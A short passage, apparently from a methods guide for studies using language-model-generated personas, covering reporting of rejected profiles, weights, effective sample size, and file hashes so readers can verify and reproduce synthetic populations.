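| Rejected personas | Profile, combination and reason | 12 rejected, all replaced from the same combination |
| Weights | Each persona's weight, the formula and the effective sample size | Rural 0.4, urban 1.6; effective size 14.7 |

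Readers need the complete profiles because a seed doesn't reproduce a language model's text, and a company may withdraw the model. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets readers confirm that they have the same version. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) describes a synthetic population of 100,000 people that comes with hashes, validation reports and the commands needed to reproduce it.

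The rejected profiles let readers check whether the study turned away some kinds of people, such as the unemployed, more often than others.
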